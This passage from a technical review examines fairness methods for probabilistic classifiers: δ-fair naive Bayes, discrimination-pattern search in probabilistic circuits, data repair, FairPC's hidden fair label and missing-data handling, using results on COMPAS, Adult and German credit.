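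By that standard, none of the four methods beats guessing on German credit, and the δ-fair model's lead over the unconstrained one is six people in 1,000. These figures are no evidence that fairness is free there, because no model had learned enough to lose much accuracy. On COMPAS the four methods are within half a percentage point of one another, which would also be unsurprising if one outcome were very common. (The other paper uses different versions of COMPAS, so its class shares don't settle this.)

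On Adult, the most informative case, the δ-fair model is about seven points better than guessing, while the two-model method only matches guessing and the model trained on repaired data does far worse. The δ-fair model is also 1.6 points better than the unconstrained one, likely because naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence more than once. If a sensitive attribute mostly repeats what other features already show, limiting its influence corrects part of that error.

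All these accuracies are for records with no missing features. Choi and colleagues don't report how accurate the δ-fair model is when features are missing, although the method was designed for that situation.

### Repairing the data instead

A simpler approach would be to remove the bias from the data and then train as usual. Both teams tested this with the repair method of Feldman and colleagues, which has a setting λ between 0 (no repair) and 1 (full repair). Choi and colleagues trained naive Bayes models on the repaired data, and Selvam and colleagues trained probabilistic circuits. The results for COMPAS are:

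| Repair λ | Naive Bayes patterns, δ = 0.1 | Circuit patterns, δ = 0.1 | Circuit patterns, δ = 0.05 | Circuit's parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,695 | 1,761 | 3,866 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 2,504 | 311 | 1,320 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 2,471 | 11 | 488 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 2,470 | 64 | 659 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 3,069 | 74 | 894 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 34 | 578 | 0.022 |

The parity gap is the largest difference in the chance of a favourable decision between any two combinations of sensitive values. The circuits repaired at 0.9 and 0.99, like the one repaired at 0.95 described earlier, have a gap below 0.02 but hundreds of patterns at δ = 0.05. Stronger repair doesn't reliably reduce the number of patterns. The circuit with the smallest parity gap has nearly twice as many as the one repaired at 0.9.

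Partial repair does even less for naive Bayes, which keeps about 2,500 patterns and at λ = 0.99 has more than it started with. This is because the repair alters the non-sensitive features, while the likelihood ratio of a sensitive attribute in naive Bayes depends only on that attribute and the decision. Disclosing the sensitive attribute is therefore as strong evidence as before, however thorough the repair.

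That makes the zero at full repair puzzling. Married people over 30 had a score of 0.19 when no other features were known, and changing the ordinary features cannot affect that score in a naive Bayes model. The full repair must therefore have also changed the decisions or the sensitive attributes, which Choi and colleagues don't mention.

Full repair is still competitive on COMPAS and German credit, where it left no patterns at δ = 0.1 and its accuracy was within a percentage point of the δ-fair model's. It also removed every pattern on Adult, but its accuracy there fell to 0.325. Full repair comes with no proof that every pattern is gone, so one would have to run the search afterwards to check.

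### Training circuits

The 2020 training method relies on naive Bayes for both the form of its constraints and the speed of its search. Selvam and colleagues extended only the search to probabilistic circuits and left training to future work, as did Choi in her dissertation.

Jojic worked on this problem in his student project with Choi at Arizona State. His method first uses a neural network to turn the ordinary features into new ones. The network learns to keep information that helps predict the decision and hide information that would reveal a sensitive attribute, which weakens proxies. A probabilistic circuit then learns from the new features in rounds. Each round finds high-scoring patterns and adjusts the circuit to lower their scores while still fitting the data and predicting the decision well. A random selection of the patterns carries over to the next round, and training ends when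 the highest score is below a chosen threshold.

In the poster's method, a pattern adds a penalty that training can trade off against accuracy, whereas the 2020 method sets a limit that the solver must satisfy. The poster doesn't specify whether the last step is an exact search or only samples. An exact search would provide a certificate however the circuit was trained, so the difference would matter little. If the last step only samples, the circuit might still have patterns.

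A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary neural network needs all the original features to compute its outputs, which are now the circuit's inputs. Although the circuit itself can handle missing inputs, the network can't compute them if an applicant leaves a box on the form empty. Something has to fill in the missing value first, and a certificate for the circuit would not cover that step.

Jojic tested the method on COMPAS and reports that, after training, the ordinary features give a uniform distribution over the values of a sensitive attribute. But when those features reveal nothing about a person's group, the right estimate is each group's share of the population. A literally uniform distribution is therefore wrong unless all groups are equally large. A circuit that treats a small minority as half the population would compute its discrimination scores from the wrong averages. His profile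 page, Arizona State University's *Marko Jojic* (2025), lists no later project that might resolve this.

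## Whether a guarantee about the model holds for real people

A certificate is a proof about a probabilistic model, and the model may describe the population badly, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper. A guarantee about groups is valid only if the model's distribution matches the population's, so their guarantee holds only where the naive Bayes assumption does.

### A false certificate

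*Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A classifier uses a person's group, A or B, and whether the person has one other feature. An auditor has a wrong model of the population, in which half of each group has the feature.

| Group | Chance with the feature | Chance without it | Real share with the feature | Real average | Average in the wrong model |
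|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The auditor would certify exact statistical parity, although the real averages are 13 percentage points apart.

One part of a δ-fairness certificate, the limit on how much disclosure can change the output, still holds when the model is wrong, because the classifier's output is whatever the model computes. Suppose the groups are equally large and a lender uses the wrong model to handle missing features. An applicant with the feature gets 0.75 if the group is withheld and 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the group, if it is disclosed. An applicant without the feature gets 0.35 if the group is withheld and 0.3 or 0.4 if it is disclosed. If the feature is missing from the file, the output is 0.55 whether or not the group is disclosed. Disclosing the group therefore changes the output by at most 0.05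 for every real applicant.

But parity for real groups no longer follows. Each group's real average differs from the overall average of 0.585 by 0.065, more than δ = 0.05 allows. Selvam and colleagues point out that estimates of how many people a pattern affects also depend on the population model.

Audits of other kinds of classifier have the same weakness. In her dissertation, Choi describes how to average any predictor's output over a separate model of the population. In her example, the average output of a predictor of healthcare costs for an insurer is 14,170 for women and 13,196 for men. The difference of 974 is only as reliable as the model of how women's and men's features are distributed.

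### FairPC and the hidden fair label

Even a model that fits the data closely can be unfair if the data are biased. For example, datasets on reoffending usually record whether someone was arrested again, which is not the same as reoffending. The 2021 paper's method, FairPC, tries to address both problems. It is a probabilistic circuit with two labels for each person: the recorded one and a hidden one, which stands for the decision without discrimination. The model makes three assumptions:

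- The hidden label is independent of the sensitive attribute, so it satisfies statistical parity exactly in the model.
- The recorded label is a copy of the hidden one with errors, and the error rates depend on the group.
- Within each group, the recorded label is independent of the other features once the hidden label is known.

The other features can depend on one another, on the group and on the hidden label. FairPC makes a prediction by computing the probability that the hidden label is favourable, given whatever information is recorded about the person.

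Without the third assumption, the model could fit any data well with a meaningless hidden label, such as one that is favourable for everybody. The assumption requires any link between the features and the recorded label within a group to go through the hidden label. For example, if men with steady jobs get more loans than other men, the hidden label must be related to both jobs and loans.

Because the label is hidden, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck fit the model by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current model to compute the chance that each record's hidden label is favourable. The second re-estimates the circuit's weights, counting a record with a chance of 0.7 as 0.7 of a favourable case and 0.3 of an unfavourable one. Repeating these steps never lowers the likelihood of the data. The same procedure can handle missing features in the training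 records.

The result depends on where the fitting starts. Swapping "favourable" and "unfavourable" throughout the hidden label leaves the likelihood unchanged but reverses every prediction. The team therefore starts with the hidden label equal to the recorded one, reasoning that the two should differ only as far as fairness requires. In the paper's appendix, some runs from random starting points swapped the hidden values for the majority group. These swaps were hard to spot from the likelihood. With ten features, the average log-likelihood was −7.024 for random starts and −7.022 when starting from the recorded label.

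(The start can't be exactly equal. Expectation maximisation never changes a probability of zero, so the two labels would stay identical forever. The fitted models do contain errors in the recorded labels, so the program presumably starts slightly away from equality.)

### What the tests found

The team compared FairPC with a circuit that has no hidden label and with two naive Bayes methods by Calders and Verwer, one of which has a hidden label. The sensitive attribute was ethnicity on COMPAS and sex on the other two datasets. The F1 score measures agreement with the recorded labels and suits data where one outcome is rare. Log-likelihoods are per record.

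| Dataset | Measure | Two naive Bayes models | Naive Bayes, hidden label | Circuit, no hidden label | FairPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Log-likelihood | −4.228 | −4.210 | −3.922 | −3.919 |
| | F1 score | 0.808 | 0.897 | 0.723 | 0.868 |
| | Group gap | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Adult | Log-likelihood | −6.764 | −6.515 | −5.980 | −5.962 |
| | F1 score | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.649 | 0.674 |
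| | Group gap | 0.205 | 0.132 | 0.084 | 0.028 |
| German credit | Log-likelihood | −12.207 | −11.999 | −11.454 | −11.422 |
| | F1 score | 0.665 | 0.475 | 0.663 | 0.641 |
| | Group gap | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

(The table in the conference version swaps the names of the two middle models. The appendix and Choi's dissertation have them the right way round.)

FairPC fits best on all three datasets, though its lead over the circuit without a hidden label is not statistically significant on German credit. Most of the improvement comes from letting the features depend on one another. On Adult, FairPC gives each record about 74% more probability than the naive Bayes model with a hidden label, but only about 2% more than the circuit without one.

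FairPC also has the smallest group gap of the four on COMPAS and Adult, but not the smallest of all the methods tested. On Adult, three ways of training a fair logistic regression had gaps of 0.007 to 0.019, against 0.028 for FairPC, and one of them was practically as accurate (0.821 against 0.822).

The F1 scores deserve little weight, because two of the scores for COMPAS cannot both be right for the same data. The four models in the table have accuracies between 0.877 and 0.881 on COMPAS. At those accuracies, an F1 score of 0.723 requires that at most about 28% of people have the positive label, while a score of 0.897 requires that at least about 52% do. FairPC also assumes that the recorded labels are biased, so agreement with them is not the goal.

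The hidden label is independent of the group in the model, where each group's average is taken over the model's distribution of that group's features. The test averages over real people's features, so apart from chance, the remaining gap comes from the model's errors about the population, as in the false certificate. On COMPAS and Adult, the gap shrinks each time the fit improves. On German credit it doesn't, perhaps because 1,000 records are too few to measure it well.

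The real datasets have no fair labels to check against, so the team also generated artificial data. In these data, half of each group had a favourable hidden label, but the recorded label was favourable for 65% of the majority and 45% of the minority. FairPC recovered the hidden labels more accurately than the other methods, beating one of the fair logistic regressions by about 0.17. But the data came from a circuit that satisfied all of FairPC's assumptions, so the test shows that the method can work when those assumptions are true. Nobody knows whether they are true for COMPAS or Adult.

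### If the groups really differ

FairPC treats any difference between the groups' rates of favourable labels as error in the records. On Adult, the fitted model implies that about 60% of women with a favourable hidden label have an unfavourable recorded one. But the recorded label in Adult is an income bracket, and the women in the data did earn less, so those records aren't mistakes. The hidden label could stand for what women would earn in a fairer world, but the data don't show that this would equal what men earn.

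*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that doesn't assume equal rates. The user describes how the labels became biased in a short program of probabilistic logical rules, such as "10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods are refused". A neural network trained through these rules then learns to predict the unbiased label. In tests on artificial data where the groups really differed, the method came close to the true difference when it had the correct error rates, while methods that enforce parity pushed the difference to zero.

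They also tested FairPC on records of 856 students. Annotators whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students had guessed who would pass an exam, and the actual results were also known. FairPC was trained on the guesses, but it predicted the actual results better than the other bias-reducing methods did. The other methods appeared better when scored against the biased guesses. Biased labels could similarly distort any comparison that scores FairPC against recorded labels.

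The drawback is that somebody must supply the error rates, either from background knowledge or from a sample with both biased and unbiased labels. Adriaensen and colleagues don't try to learn the rates together with the classifier, as FairPC does, because different rates can fit the data equally well. In a small example, half of each group has a favourable recorded label, and 60% of these people have a steady job, compared with 40% of the rest. One explanation is that every label is correct. Another is that a quarter of the favourable labels and a quarter of the unfavourable ones are wrong, and that 70% of people with a favourable hidden label have a steady job, compared with 30% of the others. Both explanations fit the data, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. But someone with a steady job has a 0.6 chance of a favourable hidden label under the first explanation and a 0.7 chance under the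 second.

Both explanations satisfy FairPC's three assumptions. FairPC would choose the first because it starts there. Restricting how the features relate can narrow the choice, but then the answer depends on those restrictions. FairPC is best suited to a dataset with no unbiased labels, where there are good outside reasons to believe that the groups' true rates are equal.

### Parity can hide discrimination patterns

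FairPC guarantees parity only when the sensitive attribute is the only feature observed. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of each has a favourable hidden label. In group A, 90% of people with a favourable label have a steady job, as do 10% of the others. In group B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Someone with a steady job then has a 0.75 probability of a favourable label if their group is unknown, 0.9 if it is A and 0.6 if it is B. Parity is exact, but the discrimination scores, which measure the change from 0.75 when the group is known, are +0.15 and −0.15. The repaired COMPAS circuits had the same problem on a larger scale.

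A further check could close this gap in the guarantee. FairPC learns its structure with Strudel, the algorithm Selvam and colleagues used for their search, so the search should in principle work on FairPC. Neither team reports trying this. Removing any patterns the search found would still require a training method for circuits.

### When a blank is informative

All these models sum over the possible values of a missing feature, which assumes that people who don't report that feature are no different from others with the same recorded information.

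In the example network, applicants with y₁ who withhold X get a chance of 0.636, the average for everybody with y₁. But disclosing x helps and disclosing not x hurts, so applicants with not x have more reason to withhold X. If half of them withhold it, but only a tenth of applicants with x do, the true chance among those who withhold X is 0.512. Relative to that figure, disclosing not x lowers the chance by 0.100 instead of 0.225, and disclosing x raises it by 0.225 instead of 0.100. There is still a discrimination pattern at δ = 0.2, but it now involves applicants who disclose x instead of those who disclose not x.

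Summing out is correct when the chance that a value is missing depends only on the recorded values, which statisticians call "missing at random". If the chance depends on nothing, the data are "missing completely at random", and if it depends on the missing value itself, as in the example, they are "missing not at random". The team tested FairPC only on training data with values missing completely at random, and measured only how well it fitted. In the appendix, they leave the effects on predictions and fairness to future work.

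Filling in the missing values is not obviously better. Choi reports that averaging over missing features gave more accurate predictions than several ways of filling them in. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) compared fairness across four types of classifier, on data with values removed in each of the three ways. Deleting incomplete records gave the fairest results on average. The least fair combination was filling in the most common value when data were missing completely at random, so crude handling can do harm even if the blanks carry no information. The comparison didn't include summing out. Deletion is also of limited use to a lender, who can drop incomplete records from the training data but still has to decide on applicants who leave a box blank.

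A probabilistic circuit could instead treat "left blank" as one more value of the feature. It could then learn what a blank indicates about an applicant, and the discrimination score would compare disclosing with withholding. This would require training data on which boxes each applicant left blank and the applicant's outcome, and the circuit might need retraining if applicants changed what they disclose.

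### Who decides what to trade away

Choi and colleagues describe a tension between a probabilistic model's fidelity to the population, its fairness and its tractability, meaning whether exact probabilities can be computed in reasonable time. Their naive Bayes classifiers give up some fidelity to be fair and tractable. A more general model could be both more faithful and fairer, but computing exact probabilities would usually take too long. Another option is a model that is more faithful and still tractable, but less fair.

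Probabilistic circuits ease this tension because they fit the data better and still allow exact computation, though the search for discrimination patterns becomes much slower. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck considered and rejected deep generative models, such as the networks that generate realistic images. These models can be very expressive, but they allow only approximate calculations or have no explicit likelihood, so the fairness guarantees would no longer hold.

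Choosing among these options requires knowledge that isn't built into the algorithms. The 2020 paper calls its method a tool for domain experts, who understand how the data arose and which assumptions are reasonable. Selvam and colleagues likewise leave experts and developers to interpret each pattern in context, and stress that theirs is one notion of fairness among many. Letting experts choose which patterns matter is hard to reconcile with the certificate, which requires that no pattern remain. An expert who considers one pattern justified must give up the certificate, raise δ or stop treating the attribute as sensitive.

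*The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) considers who should have this authority. It examines a California law that would have replaced money bail partly with risk-assessment algorithms, which voters rejected in a 2020 referendum. The paper describes a tension between setting a single statewide standard of fairness and fitting the tool to local conditions. One problem it discusses is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole.

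A fairness guarantee can hold within each county but fail across counties. Suppose a tool gives everyone in one county a 0.8 chance of release and everyone in another a 0.4 chance, regardless of group. Each county has exact parity. But if 80% of one group live in the first county and 80% of the other group live in the second, the groups' average chances across both counties are 0.72 and 0.48. A county auditor would approve the tool and a state auditor might reject it, though both calculated correctly. Choi concludes that policy designers must pay close attention to who gets authority and discretion over the tools.
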